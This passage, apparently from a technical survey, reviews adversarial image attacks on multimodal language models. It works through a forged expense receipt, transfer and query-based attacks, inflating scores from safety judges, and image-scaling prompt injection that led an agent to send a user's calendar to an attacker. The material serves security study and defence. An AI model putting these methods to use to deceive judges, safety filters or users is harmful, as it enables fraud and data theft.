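A jailbreak has no such ready-made target, since no ordinary photograph makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The attacker has to search for unusual features that happen to make one particular projector and language model comply. This would explain why sharing a vision encoder did not help jailbreaks transfer between models in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments. In the usual training procedure they describe, developers adjust the projector and the language model but not the encoder, so two models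 that share an encoder should compute the same features from an image. If the image jailbreaks only one of them, the attack must depend on the projector or the language model.

A result from Yuan and colleagues also fits this explanation. They repeated their attack on versions of the models that reason at length before answering. The success rate rose from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and fell from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. More reasoning did little to correct the description, presumably because the model was reasoning from false visual information.

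But neither experiment isolates the effect of the goal. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised the models' answers, whereas Jia and colleagues optimised the encoders' features and could draw on two more years of research on transfer. The jailbreak image also had to work on many requests, while the misdescribed photograph had to work with only one prompt. A fair comparison would use the same surrogates, budget and targets for both goals.

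Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that multimodal models may resist transfer attacks better than image classifiers do. Jia and colleagues' results make this hard to believe as a general claim, although it may still be true of universal jailbreaks. Resistance to universal jailbreaks would do little to reassure an expense department, which is concerned about the model misreading images.

### What counts as a success

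A closed model answers in free text, so researchers need a rule for deciding whether a description is close enough to the target. In both feature-matching studies, the closed model describes the perturbed image and, separately, the target image. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1 without seeing either image.

The judge's instructions favour the attacker in some respects. The judge is told to check whether the two texts have the same main subject, to ignore fine details, and not to lower the score much for extra information unless it contradicts the other text. A description of a street with a faint cat over it might therefore count as a success, even though a person reading it would suspect something was wrong with the image.

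Jia and colleagues count a score of at least 0.5 as a success. The scoring instructions assign 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject that differ in perspective or omit details. The average score across the five newest models was 0.54, so a stricter threshold could change the headline figure considerably.

#### The effect of the threshold

Yuan and colleagues report FRA-Attack's results at four thresholds. The 0.5 row contains the figures from their main results.

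| Minimum score | Rough meaning in the judge's instructions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Same general theme | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | Same subject, with missing details | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | Same subject and core meaning | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | Nearly the same description | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

Every column uses the same images and answers. On GPT-5.4, the attack works three times in four or one time in 26, depending on the threshold. The three models rank in the same order at every threshold, so the scores are more informative about which model is weaker than about how often an attacker would get what they want.

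The 0.9 row does not give the true success rate either, because two accurate descriptions of the same photograph can emphasise different things and score below 0.9. Interpreting that row requires knowing how often two descriptions of an unaltered target image reach 0.9.

As a check on the judge, Yuan and colleagues also counted keywords. GPT-4o picked up to three nouns from the description of the target image, and the researchers looked for those nouns or their synonyms in the description of the perturbed image. At least one appeared in 73% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92% on Claude Opus 4.6, but all of them appeared in only 20% and 28%, respectively. The keyword counts show the same steep decline as the similarity scores, though they are not fully independent of GPT-4o.

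#### The missing baseline

An attack's formal definition requires the unperturbed image to fail the success test. Random pairs of photographs usually meet this condition, but some unperturbed images can pass if the threshold is lenient. Yuan and colleagues tested four weak older attacks on 100 pairs each. At a threshold of 0.3, they succeeded in 3% to 9% of cases on GPT-5.4, but in 54% to 68% on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. FRA-Attack scored 77.3% on Gemma.

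Four attacks that fail nearly everywhere else are unlikely to work well on this one model. More likely, the judge gives Gemma's descriptions high scores even when the perturbation has done little. The published tables have no row for unperturbed images, so they do not show how much of the 77.3% is due to the attack.

The scoring appears to be repeatable. Both groups tested M-Attack-V2, an older attack, on GPT-5.4 and measured success rates of 38.3% and 37.9%. The agreement is partly luck, since they used different surrogates and slightly different prompts.

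#### "Describe this image"

Yuan and colleagues prompted the models with "Describe this image." Jia and colleagues added a limit of 25 words. Neither group used the prompt in the search, so the perturbations do not depend on its exact wording. The prompt still affects the results, because it does not specify what the model should mention, and a 25-word description has room for little beyond the main subject. A question about how many cars are in the street would direct the model to the cars and might get a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues leave question answering and longer conversations to future work.

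The expense system asks for a merchant, a date and a total. Suppose the employee uses these methods with the €41.80 receipt as the source image and a similar receipt for €91.80 as the target. The model might describe both as "a restaurant receipt printed on white paper". The judge would give a score close to 1 and record a success, even if the employee had changed nothing. A useful test for this attacker would compare only the two totals.

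The search may also be poorly suited to the task. Encoders like CLIP probably summarise the two receipts in almost the same way, so pulling one summary towards the other does little to turn a 4 into a 9. Yuan and colleagues say that their method is not designed for images with a lot of text, such as screenshots. The 66.7% average is therefore evidence that an attacker can often change what a closed model identifies as the subject of a photograph, but it doesn't measure how often the employee could change a single digit.

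### When the attacker does not know the image

The attackers in both feature-matching studies know the exact source image, as the employee does. Other attackers have to choose a perturbation before seeing the image, as the maker of a receipt-scanning app would if it added the same faint pattern to every photograph its users took.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, tested this weaker assumption with a method called TarVRoM-Attack. It looks for one perturbation per target that works on average over many source images and models:

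minimise over δ: E_x E_f [L(x + δ, x_tar; f)], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

E_x is the average over source images, E_f is the average over models, and L measures how much the model's answer to the perturbed image differs from its answer to the target image. The attacker cannot compute this average loss directly without access to the closed models, so they search using public encoders and a small set of sample photographs.

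For each of 100 target images, the researchers searched for a perturbation using 20 photographs and tested it on 30 others. They compared it with FOA-Attack, which preceded IAU-FOA and fits a perturbation to one image at a time. The table gives success rates on photographs used in the search ("seen") and on new ones ("unseen").

| Target model | FOA-Attack, seen | FOA-Attack, unseen | TarVRoM-Attack, seen | TarVRoM-Attack, unseen |
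|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 3.3% | 85.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 85.4% | 3.1% | 75.5% | 56.7% |
| Claude | 18.0% | 2.6% | 25.0% | 15.9% |

An attacker using FOA-Attack almost has to know the source image, because its perturbations nearly always failed when moved to other photographs. TarVRoM-Attack lost much less effectiveness, so an attacker using a method like it can do without the exact image.

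Attackers still need sample images. With two sample photographs, TarVRoM-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 95% of seen images but only 9% of unseen ones. The rate on unseen images rose to 27.0% with five samples, 42.3% with ten and 61.7% with 20. Additional samples forced the search to find a pattern that worked whatever image it was added to, instead of exploiting peculiarities of two photographs.

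The small gap between the 61.7% and the 66.7% that Jia and colleagues report is not good evidence that knowing the image hardly matters. Lu, Yu and colleagues count any score above 0.3 as a success, and in the judge's instructions 0.3 corresponds to a shared general theme. The average score on unseen images against GPT-4o was only 0.27. In a keyword test, the description contained at least one of the target's three keywords in 52.0% of cases and all three in 9.9%. Lu, Yu and colleagues also attacked older models than Jia and colleagues did.

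"Unseen" also has a limited meaning here, because the sample and test photographs come from the same collection. A pattern computed on holiday photographs might do worse on receipts. Most of a scanned receipt is white, with pixel values at or near the maximum of 255, so a pattern that raises about as many values as it lowers would lose nearly half of its changes on white paper. The maker of the scanning app could reduce this problem by computing the pattern on 20 receipts of its own, since it knows what kind of document its users will photograph.

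## What the attacker can submit and observe

An attacker can know how a model works without being able to submit an image to it. If the company ran an open model on its own computers, a stranger could download the same weights and compute a perturbation that makes the model read €41.80 as €91.80, but couldn't file a claim without an employee account. The opposite case is at least as common. A customer of a commercial service can submit thousands of images and read every answer while knowing nothing about the encoder, the projector or the weights.

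Vassilev and colleagues classify access as a capability and treat knowledge separately. Access has two parts, submitting an image and observing what the model does with it, and an attacker who can do the first can't always do the second. A hotel that gives its guests perturbed receipts can get images into a company's expense system but never sees the model's answer. An employee who submits a receipt sees only what the company pays.

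### Four levels of observation

| Level | What the attacker gets back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | Nothing before the attack itself | The hotel |
| Final text | The words of the answer | An employee who rents the same model privately |
| Token scores | The probability of each candidate for the next token | The same employee, if the interface returns scores |
| Gradients | How the loss changes with every pixel value | Anyone who runs the model on their own computer |

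In the expense system, the employee sees less than the final text, because a payment reveals the total but not the merchant, the date or any uncertainty stated in the model's output. At the other extreme, a service has no reason to return gradients, so an attacker normally needs the weights to compute them. Gradient access and knowledge of the weights therefore normally go together.

### Attacks that use scores

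An attacker who receives scores can estimate a gradient without seeing the weights. Let L be the loss on the answer the attacker wants, for example −log P("9") at the point where the model writes the first digit of the total. The attacker picks a direction u, which is an array of the same shape as the image, and a small step h. Two queries then give the slope of the loss in that direction:

[L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)] / 2h ≈ ⟨∇L, u⟩

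If u changes one pixel value at a time, estimating a single gradient for the A4 page, with its 4.9 million values, takes 9.8 million queries. Attackers therefore use directions that change many values together. Random directions work because their average, weighted by the measured slopes, points roughly the same way as the true gradient if enough directions are used. Smooth patterns reduce the number of queries further. An attacker who varies only a coarse grid of 32 × 32 colours, stretched over the page, has 3,072 values to set and can measure all their slopes with 6,144 queries.

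*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, describes an attack of this kind. The researchers assumed that the attacker can query the model and see next-token scores, and they restricted the search to smooth, low-frequency patterns. They tested the attack on the medical model MedGemma, in versions with 4 and 27 billion parameters, and on the general model Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion. The models answered multiple-choice medical questions about images that included X-rays, pathology slides and electrocardiograms. The attack changed more than 40% of the answers that were originally correct. It worked better when it could change colours than when it could change only brightness, as expected, because a brightness change sets one number per pixel instead of three.

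The multiple-choice format helps this attacker a great deal because the whole answer is one letter, so the next-token scores are in effect the class scores of an image classifier. A receipt total takes several tokens, and if an interface returned scores for only the few most likely tokens, "9" might not be among them at the start. The goal was also untargeted, since any wrong answer counted as success.

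The researchers conclude that keeping the weights secret is not enough to make a clinical system robust. This conclusion follows for a system that exposes token scores. Providers can change whether their interfaces return these scores at any time, so a threat model that assumes access to them should name the product and the date. A test of this attack does not measure its success rate against an interface that returns only text.

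### Attacks that use decisions

Some attacks on classifiers need only the final label. The attacker starts from an image that already gets the answer they want and moves it towards the image they want to submit. In the expense system, the starting image could be a genuine receipt for €91.80 in the same layout. The employee blends it with the €41.80 receipt and asks the model for the total. Each answer halves the range of blends in which the total could change, so ten queries locate the change to about one part in a thousand.

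The blend at that point will probably still show a visible 9. In the Boundary Attack, an early method that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker then makes small random moves and keeps those that preserve the wrong answer. Repeating this can bring the image closer to the original. A later method, HopSkipJump, needs fewer queries because it uses the labels on either side of the boundary to estimate the boundary's direction. With either method, the employee may still end up with a blurry forgery that is not within ε of the €41.80 receipt.

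Vassilev and colleagues say that recent query-based techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. That figure does not apply to models that answer in free text.

### Why free text is poor feedback

When a classifier's score for the wanted class rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the attacker learns that the last change to the image helped. A model that answers in sentences will usually give the same description before and after such a small improvement. If the wording does change, for example from "a restaurant bill" to "a receipt from a restaurant", the attack may be no closer to succeeding. The attacker has to convert each answer into a number, for instance by measuring its similarity to the wanted description, and that number stays flat for long stretches or moves at random.

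If the service picks its words at random according to their probabilities, the attacker can estimate a score by asking the same question repeatedly. The share of N answers that contain the wanted word estimates its probability p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). When p is near one half, reducing that error to one percentage point takes 2,500 queries, and the attacker needs two such estimates for each slope. When p is nearly zero, as it is at the start of most targeted attacks, the wanted word may never appear.

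Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested AttackVLM, an older attack that relies on text feedback. It computes a perturbation on one public encoder, then tries to improve it by estimating gradients from the target's answers. With about 800 queries per image, it succeeded on 3% of image pairs against GPT-5, 2% against Gemini-3.5-Flash and none against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without queries, perturbations from the same encoder succeeded on 4%, 1% and 3%, respectively. The queries therefore seem not to have helped, but one method that started from such a weak perturbation cannot show that text feedback is useless to every attacker.

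### VISTA: counting the queries

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's own attack, VISTA, uses the model's text answers only to identify which parts of the picture matter. A gradient search on surrogates then determines the pixel changes. The paper defines its threat model by Q_v, the number of queries the attacker sends to the target while constructing the image, excluding the final submission.

To find the important regions, VISTA covers part of the source image with a grey square of 32 × 32 pixels and gives a model three prompts. The first is for a neutral description, the second tests whether the model recognises the target subject, and the third nudges the model towards seeing it. VISTA repeats this for 40 positions of the square and queries the uncovered image once, which takes 3 × 40 + 1 = 121 queries. Each position's score is a weighted average of the change in the neutral description (40%),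 the model's readiness to accept the target subject under the second prompt (25%) and the third (20%), and how far the neutral description moved from the source subject to the target subject (15%).

The search on eight public encoders then concentrates the perturbation where the scores are high, with no value changing by more than 16/255.

In VISTA-Victim, the attacker asks the target model these questions. In VISTA-Proxy, the attacker instead asks Qwen3-VL, an open model running on their own computer, and sends nothing to the target model. The table gives success rates on 100 pairs of source and target images per model.

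| Queries to the target, per image | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (121 to Qwen3-VL instead) | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| 61 | 90% | 79% | 59% |
| 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 241 | 97% | 86% | 72% |
| 361 | 96% | 87% | 71% |

#### What the small gap means

Using 121 queries instead of none raised the success rate by four to six percentage points. With 100 pairs per model, the increase may be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on all three models. On Claude, for example, they run from 54.2% to 72.7% without queries and from 60.4% to 78.1% with them. Across all three models, the attack succeeded 238 times out of 300 without queries and 252 times with them. The average similarity between the descriptions of the perturbed and target images also gives little evidence that queries help. It was 0.54, 0.51 and 0.50 without queries, and 0.55, 0.50 and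 0.44 with them.

In the row for 61 queries, querying the target about 20 positions gave slightly worse results than querying Qwen3-VL about 40, so the amount of probing may matter more than which model the attacker probes. Without probing, VISTA-Victim's success rate fell from 70% to 19% on Claude, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5. M-Attack, an older attack that uses no probing, reached 96% on GPT-5.

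A provider would not have stopped this attack by limiting or monitoring queries, because an attacker can do nearly as well without sending any. Query access could still help other attacks by more than five points, since VISTA uses its queries only to decide where to perturb the image, not how. An attacker with the same 121 queries could instead compute 121 different images, try each one on the target, and submit one that worked.

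"Zero queries" also describes the work on each image, not the development of the method. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared seven ranges for the setting that controls how tightly the attack concentrates the perturbation, and measured success on the three commercial models. On GPT-5, the success rate varied from about 57% to 97% depending on the range. They then used the best range throughout. Someone who copies the published settings benefits from those queries without having to send them, but someone developing a new attack would have to guess the settings or send their own queries.

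The rates depend on a lenient threshold, a similarity score of 0.3. Three human annotators mostly agreed with the results at this threshold, judging 77.7% of 300 VISTA-Proxy outputs successful, compared with 79.3% for the automatic judge. At a threshold of 0.5, however, VISTA-Victim's rates fall to 69%, 59% and 31%. At the original threshold but with a budget of 8/255, as in the sample claim about the expense system, they are 82%, 46% and 5%.

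Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 of the VISTA-Proxy images by hand through the companies' ordinary websites, and report an overall success rate of 92%. The average in the main test was 79.3%, so these 100 images were probably easier than the full set. Still, the result shows that the attack works through the upload button available to every customer, without API access.

### A query budget for the receipt

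Suppose the employee learns which model the company uses and opens a private account with the provider. For illustration, assume that each query with a full-page receipt costs one US cent and that the provider allows 60 queries a minute. (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy paid 0.13 to 0.18 cents per query during construction, but their images were only 224 × 224 pixels, and a full page uses many more tokens.) The last column shows how long the same number of queries would take through the expense system, at 20 claims a month.

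| Queries | What they would pay for | Cost | Time, private account | Time, expense system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | VISTA's map of one image | $1.21 | 2 minutes | 6 months |
| 1,000 | The upper end of the usual range for evading a classifier | $10 | 17 minutes | 4 years |
| 6,144 | One gradient over a 32 × 32 colour grid, from scores | $61 | 1 hour 42 minutes | 26 years |
| 9.8 million | One gradient over every pixel value, from scores | $98,000 | 16 weeks | 41,000 years |

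An employee who stands to gain €50 per receipt could afford the prices in the top two rows. Price becomes an obstacle for a score-based search, which needs a new gradient at every step. A hundred steps on the colour grid would cost about $6,100, more than a hundred successful claims would bring in.

The expense system is far too slow to use for feedback, and it could not run VISTA anyway, because VISTA needs three different prompts and the company's prompt is fixed. A careful employee would therefore develop the image on the private account and submit only the finished version. The plan's weakness is that the employee must guess the wording of the company's prompt.

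Even a slow system gives the employee repeated attempts. If a perturbation fails and the model correctly reports €41.80, the company pays what it owes and the expense claim looks like any other. At the rate in the sample claim, one false total per thousand receipts, an employee who files 20 perturbed receipts a month makes 240 attempts a year. If these are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 21%. A threat model should therefore state the number of submissions as well as the number of queries, because a success rate that looks negligible for one image may not be negligible across all the images one person submits.

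### Who supplies the image and who writes the prompt

The employee's difficulty with the fixed prompt is common to many attackers. Three roles cover most cases.

| Attacker | Who writes the prompt | What the attacker usually sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The attacker, within the operator's standing instructions | The full answer | Someone who uploads an image to a chatbot to get forbidden content |
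| A third party whose image the system receives | The user or the operator | Nothing | The hotel, or the owner of a web page that an agent opens |
| A person whose submission the model judges | The operator | A score or a decision | The employee, or a contestant on a leaderboard |

An attacker who writes the prompt can ask again, rephrase, and adapt the image to the exact question. VISTA-Victim requires the attacker to write the prompt, at least during preparation. But such an attacker can also type anything, so a perturbed image adds to the danger only if it achieves something that text alone would not.

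A third party has to design the image for prompts they have never seen and gets no second try on the same user. They can still test the image on their own account, as the employee does. They may also be able to get feedback from the attack. If the image makes an agent open an address that the attacker controls, the visit shows that the attack worked, but a hotel that only wants its guests' claims approved would not learn whether it had succeeded.

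Someone whose submission the model is judging typically cannot change the prompt, but they often know it because organisers publish their scoring rules for fairness.

### Images that inflate their own scores

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, studied the last of these roles, in which developers use multimodal models to rate how well a generated picture matches its caption or judge whether a picture is safe to publish. In the study's threat model, the attacker submits the picture and knows the caption or safety policy and the scoring procedure, but can alter only the picture, by at most 8/255 per pixel value.

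Scoring procedures differ. VQAScore, for instance, asks whether the picture shows what the caption says, and takes the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the score. Others break the caption into many small questions or ask for a written critique with a mark. To raise scores under all of them, Wang and colleagues search for

minimise over δ: −E_q[log P("Yes" | x + δ, q)] + λ · E_m[‖h_m(x + δ) − μ_m‖²]

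The q are simple yes-or-no questions about what the picture should appear to show. They come from the caption for a quality score, or from the caption of some harmless scene for a safety score. The other term pulls the model's internal state h_m under a practice scoring prompt m towards μ_m, the average state for unaltered pictures that scored well. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Computing either term's gradient requires the weights of some model, though not necessarily the judge's.

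#### Results by level of access

The experiment used 750 pictures generated by DALL-E 3. Perturbations computed with the judge's own weights raised the average VQAScore from 63.0 to 98.6 out of 100 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 75.4 to 89.0 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In what the paper calls the grey-box setting, perturbations computed on these models also raised scores on larger models from the same families, by 13.4 points on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and 11.4 points on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

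In the black-box setting, perturbations computed on Qwen2.5-VL-7B were tested against GPT-5 using three procedures in which the model writes out a mark. The other two settings use the same procedures and source model, so the average gains in points can be compared directly.

| Scoring procedure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (own weights) | Qwen2.5-VL-32B (larger relative) | GPT-5 (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
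| VIEScore | +11.2 | +4.6 | +0.22 |
| T2I-CompBench++ | +11.2 | +6.1 | +0.70 |
| Prompt by Hwang and co-authors | +13.0 | +3.6 | +0.02 |

The GPT-5 results do not support Wang and colleagues' claim that the attack transfers robustly to commercial models and successfully deceives them. The gains on GPT-5 are no bigger than the 0.2 to 0.8 points that random noise alone added to the 32-billion-parameter model's scores on the same three procedures. An attacker with these perturbations would gain a great deal from having the judge's weights, something from having those of a smaller related model, and practically nothing from knowing only GPT-5's scoring procedure.

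Differences in method help explain the contrast with VISTA's 93% on GPT-5. VISTA used eight encoders and twice the pixel budget, and it replaced one subject with another. Wang and colleagues used a single surrogate and optimised its answers and internal states, an approach closer to the jailbreak images that mostly failed to transfer. In their black-box test, they also sent no queries to GPT-5 during the search, although their definition of black-box access includes seeing the model's outputs. Their result is therefore little evidence of how well a contestant could do by trying many versions and keeping the best.

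#### Judges built from public models

Many organisations build a judge by fine-tuning an open model, and keeping the fine-tuning secret gives them only limited protection. Wang and colleagues tested two specialised safety judges that other developers had built on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. Perturbations computed on public models from those families raised the average safety score that the judges gave to unsafe images, from 26.5 to 60.7 for PerspectiveVision and from 34.8 to 61.7 for LLaVA-Reward.

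With full access, the attack could raise safety scores even more, though the effect varied with the model and the prompt. Under a short safety prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 750 unsafe images an average score of 27.9 before the attack and 83.3 after it. Under the same prompt, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average rose only from 78.1 to 80.3, but it had rated the images as fairly safe before the attack. These averages don't show how many images a website would have published, which depends on the score at which the site blocks an image.

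#### How much a judge reveals

The attacks a contestant can attempt depend on what the judge's operator publishes. A leaderboard that returned a score for every picture, to several decimal places, would give contestants enough feedback for a score-based attack, even if the underlying service returned only text. If the leaderboard published only the average over 750 pictures, a perturbation that raised one picture's score by ten points would raise the average by 0.013, and rounding would probably hide the change. The contestant could still perturb all 750 pictures in the same way and watch the average, so the operator would also have to limit how often each contestant may submit.

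## What a deployed system adds between the attacker and the model

Besides limiting who may submit images and how often, the software around a deployed model decodes, resizes and filters each image before the model receives it, then checks the model's answer or acts on it. The employee's perturbation has to survive all of these steps to turn €41.80 into €91.80. Some of these steps also create ways to get a false total that would not exist if the employee could give the model an array directly.

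### Files and arrays

Researchers who perturb images usually work on an array of pixel values, while the expense system accepts a file. If decode stands for the program that turns the file into an array, the model's answer is

y = f(decode(file), p)

The formal statement of the attack limits changes to the decoded array. But an attacker who controls the file also controls its format, compression and metadata, and two programs may decode the same file differently. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) built image files that each show one picture to a person and another to a model. If the model correctly describes the picture it receives, the attack involves no adversarial example, even in the broad sense. The company could avoid the mismatch by decoding each upload once and storing the result, so that the auditor sees the image the model received.

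The difference between file and array also affects the perturbation limit. Saving a scan as a JPEG can by itself change pixel values along the edges of letters by more than 8. A limit of ε = 8 therefore has to be measured from the decoded version of the file an honest employee would have uploaded, not from the scanner's raw output.

### How preprocessing changes a perturbation

A gradient search produces fractional changes to pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers, so a change of 2.4 becomes 2. Rounding moves each value by at most 0.5. This has little effect at ε = 8 but erases a perturbation whose changes are all smaller than 0.5.

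Compression can remove much more. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, which people see less well. Suppose a plain grey patch carries a one-pixel checkerboard, with pixels alternately 3 units brighter and 3 units darker. Its strongest wave component has a strength of about 20. At quality 75, the step for that component in JPEG's standard table is 50, so 20 rounds to 0, as do all the weaker components, and the checkerboard disappears. If the pixels are 8 units brighter and darker instead, the strength is about 53, which rounds to 50, so the main component remains.

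Resizing by averaging also weakens fine patterns, as a camera's blur does. Cropping doesn't change the remaining pixel values, but it shifts them relative to the blocks that become visual tokens. If software trims ten rows from the top of a page and ten columns from the left, every 28 × 28 block covers different content, and a perturbation fitted to the old blocks may fail. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes random crops in its search for a perturbation, which should make the result less dependent on one alignment.

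Preprocessing can also enlarge a change. Suppose software rounds each pixel value to the nearest of 16 levels spaced 17 units apart. It rounds 247 to 255 but 246 to 238, so the employee's change of one unit reaches the model as a change of 17.

### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Nearest-neighbour reduction, the simplest way to shrink an image, keeps some pixels and discards the rest. Shrinking the width and height fourfold keeps one pixel from every 4 × 4 square. A 4,000 × 3,000 phone photograph goes from 12 million pixels to 750,000, and the other 11.25 million have no effect on the model's input. An attacker who knows which pixels the software keeps can set the entire small image by changing 6.25% of the large one.

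On white paper, for example, changing the kept pixel in each square from white to black turns that area solid black in the small image. At full size, the area's average value falls only from 255 to 239, because the other fifteen pixels in each square stay white. A person looking at the full-size page sees faint grey where the model receives black letters.

*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) states the two conditions for such an attack. If S is the source image, Δ the change and T the image the attacker wants the model to receive, then

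S + Δ ≈ S, and scale(S + Δ) ≈ T

Averaging all sixteen pixels equally defeats the attack in the example above, because the small image then also has the value 239. Many resizing methods fall in between. Bicubic interpolation computes each new pixel from sixteen old ones but gives some of them much more weight than others, so changing the heavily weighted pixels still has a disproportionate effect.

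#### The demonstration on Gemini products

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits applied this older idea to commercial multimodal models. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes images that looked harmless at full size but showed written instructions once the service had shrunk them. The attack worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size image, so they could not see what the model had received.

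In the most serious case, a user gave an image to the command-line tool, and the hidden text made the model send the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address. The tool was connected to Zapier, a service that lets a model operate other applications, and was configured to approve every Zapier action without asking the user. The attack therefore needed both the resizing flaw and automatic approval. Trail of Bits does not report how often any of the attacks succeeded.

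Of the eight things an attacker may know, an image-scaling attacker needs the preprocessing but not the encoder, the projector or the language model. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) lists only the scaling algorithm and the target dimensions as necessary knowledge. This information is not always easy to obtain, because libraries implement the same algorithm differently. Trail of Bits had to send test images to each product to identify its implementation.

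#### How much the image has to shrink

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect with a different mechanism. They used an image generator to hide instructions in busy textures such as foliage or woven cloth. Fine detail obscures the large letters at full size, but shrinking the image removes that detail and makes them legible. An attempt counted as a success if the model revealed the instruction when describing the smaller version of the image but not when describing the 512 × 512 version.

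Across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, the average success rate on 300 images was 58.75% at 64 × 64 pixels, 17.7% at 128 × 128, 6.9% at 224 × 224 and 5.6% at 336 × 336. The researchers shrank the images themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that any product does. On OpenAI's "low" setting, the A4 page described earlier would be resized to about 362 × 512 pixels, much larger than the sizes at which this attack worked well. The demonstration on Gemini products doesn't contradict these results, because it exploited the pixels that each resizing program weights most heavily.

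#### Does the scaling attack fit the threat model?

The attack is digital and takes place at inference time. It produces an adversarial example in the broad sense if f includes the resizing step, as it does in the formal statement, because the system as a whole responds to words that the full-size picture does not appear to contain. (The network that receives the small image makes no reading error, since the words are plainly there.)

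In its usual form, the scaling attack doesn't fit the narrow sense because it breaks the size limit. Nearest-neighbour reduction only copies values, and a weighted average with positive weights cannot enlarge a change, so if no value in the upload changes by more than 8, no value in the small image does either. Bicubic interpolation uses some negative weights and can enlarge a change, but by less than a factor of two. Black letters on white paper need a change of 255. A proof that the expense system is safe within ε = 8 would therefore not cover this attack unless the hidden letters were very faint. The images of Zhao, Ji and colleagues are further from the narrow sense, because the generator makes the whole picture and there is no original to measure a change from.

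Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them and, where shrinking is unavoidable, showing users the version the model receives. It also recommends that systems require explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. Google's response is less certain, but according to AllMind AI, a market-news site that summarised the story, the company said that the risk arose only when users overrode safety settings and was not a vulnerability in the default configuration. That answer fits the calendar theft, which relied on automatic approval, but it does not address the difference between the image the user sees and the one the model receives.

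A preview helps only if the person who sees it is not the attacker. It would protect an employee who had received a doctored hotel receipt. But the employee trying to collect €91.80 with a forged receipt would use the preview to check the forgery, so in that case the company should show it to the auditor instead.

### Purifying the input

Some defenders alter every incoming image to try to destroy any perturbation it carries. If D is the alteration, the model's answer becomes f(D(x + δ), p). Jia and colleagues tested six such defences against two older attacks and their own, IAU-FOA, which makes closed models describe one photograph as another. Total-variation minimisation smooths a picture while keeping its strong edges, a median filter replaces each value with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and ComDefend and DISCO are trained to clean images. The table gives average attack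 success rates over six commercial models, with 100 image pairs per model.

| Defence | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Reduction to 16 levels | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
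| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

IAU-FOA's average success rate across the six defences was 68.8%. DISCO cut M-Attack-V2's success rate by more than half but IAU-FOA's by less than a third, so a provider that had tested DISCO only against the older attack would have overestimated its protection. JPEG compression had little effect, perhaps because a budget of 16/255 allows patterns strong and coarse enough to survive it.

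The comparison measures the attacks' success but not the defences' effect on ordinary images, which could be serious for a receipt. A decimal point two pixels wide and two pixels high covers at most four of the nine pixels in any 3 × 3 neighbourhood, so a 3 × 3 median filter turns it white and €41.80 becomes €4180. The expense system would send that claim to a clerk, but it would do the same with many honest claims.

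#### Attackers who know about the defence

None of the three attacks in the table was designed to get past a particular defence. An attacker who knows that the company uses D can search for a δ that makes f(D(x + δ), p) wrong, much as Athalye and colleagues included a simulated camera in their search. If D changes images at random, the attacker can average over the possible changes. The 58.7% under DISCO is therefore closer to a lower bound than an upper bound for these models and images.

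Zhao, Ji and colleagues did test a defence against an attacker who knew about it. They first tried five general-purpose alterations on their textured images, including JPEG compression, blurring and random masking. The attack worked 68% of the time without a defence and 67% to 69% of the time with one. Averaging neighbouring pixels should defeat hidden text that depends on a few specific pixels, but it made no difference to text made of large shapes.

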